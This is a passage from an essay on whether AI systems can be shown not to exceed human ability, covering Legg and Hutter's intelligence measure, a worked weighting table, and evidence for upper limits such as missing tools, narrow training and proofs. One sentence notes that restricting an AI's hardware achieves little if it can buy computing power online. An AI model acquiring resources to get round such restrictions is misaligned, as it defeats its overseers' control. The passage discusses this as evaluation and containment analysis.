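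Legg and Hutter compare this with testing whether a sequence of digits is random. Statisticians can check for many kinds of pattern, but a sequence that passes every check might still contain a pattern they missed. In the same way, a system that fails every test of a dangerous ability might still have it.

Even someone who could calculate the scores would not know where to set the human limit. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a person would do in complex environments, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Leike and Hutter mention that, with suitable weights, an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. This fixes one point on the scale but does not help to locate the human score.

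A limit at the human score would also allow superhuman performance on complicated tasks. Suppose there are only three environments, which take 1, 2 and 3 bits to describe:

| Environment | Weight | Person's reward | System's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The two totals are equal because the system does slightly worse than the person in the simplest environment, which offsets its doing twice as well in the most complex one.

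The full measure has the same weakness, but much more severely. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though nearly all environments are more complex. 100 bits can store about 12 characters of text. Describing the task of running a company or designing a virus would presumably take a much longer program, so a system could be far better than people at both and still get almost the same score as they do.

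### What could be evidence of an upper limit?

To show that a system cannot do something, people need a reason that would still hold if somebody wrote a better prompt or gave the system more time. Such a reason can sometimes come from knowing how the system works and what it has access to.

The simplest limit is a lack of tools. A system with no connection to a laboratory cannot carry out an experiment by itself, however intelligent it is, though a person could carry it out on the system's instructions. This limit applies to the system and its tools together, and lasts only as long as that arrangement does. Trazzi and Yampolskiy similarly argue that restricting an AI's own hardware achieves little if the AI can buy computing power online.

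Narrow training is useful evidence that a system's abilities are narrow if its inputs and outputs are narrow too. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its task, but Aguirre notes that its training took only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. It learned from proteins and produces only protein structures, so it doesn't need to be tested for unrelated abilities such as drafting contracts. The same argument is much weaker for a language model given extra training in chemistry, because it learned about many other subjects first. A little fine-tuning might also bring out an ability that the model seemed to lack.

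Understanding a system's parts can support more detailed claims about it. In the insurance program, for example, the language model could pass on only a date, an airline and an amount of money. Aguirre's combined systems could similarly restrict what their parts pass to each other. But someone must also analyse the combination, because Aguirre accepts that enough ordinary parts, connected in the right way, might together become superhuman.

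General laws of nature limit every machine. Genewein and colleagues list several of these limits, including the speed of light, the energy that computation requires and the existence of problems that no program can solve. Most are far above anything people can do, so they are of little use for setting a human-level limit. Genewein and colleagues also say that such laws do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve something specific, such as curing ageing.

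A mathematical proof can set a much tighter limit if the task is simple enough. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up in two coin tosses. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If the player knows nothing else about the tosses, no strategy can be right more than half the time on average, so a superintelligence could do no better than a child who always guesses "one".

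In this game, people can be certain that a machine is no better than a human, without testing it or knowing how it works. But the proof depends on the rules. If the machine has a camera and can guess while the coins are still in the air, it may be able to predict how they will land.
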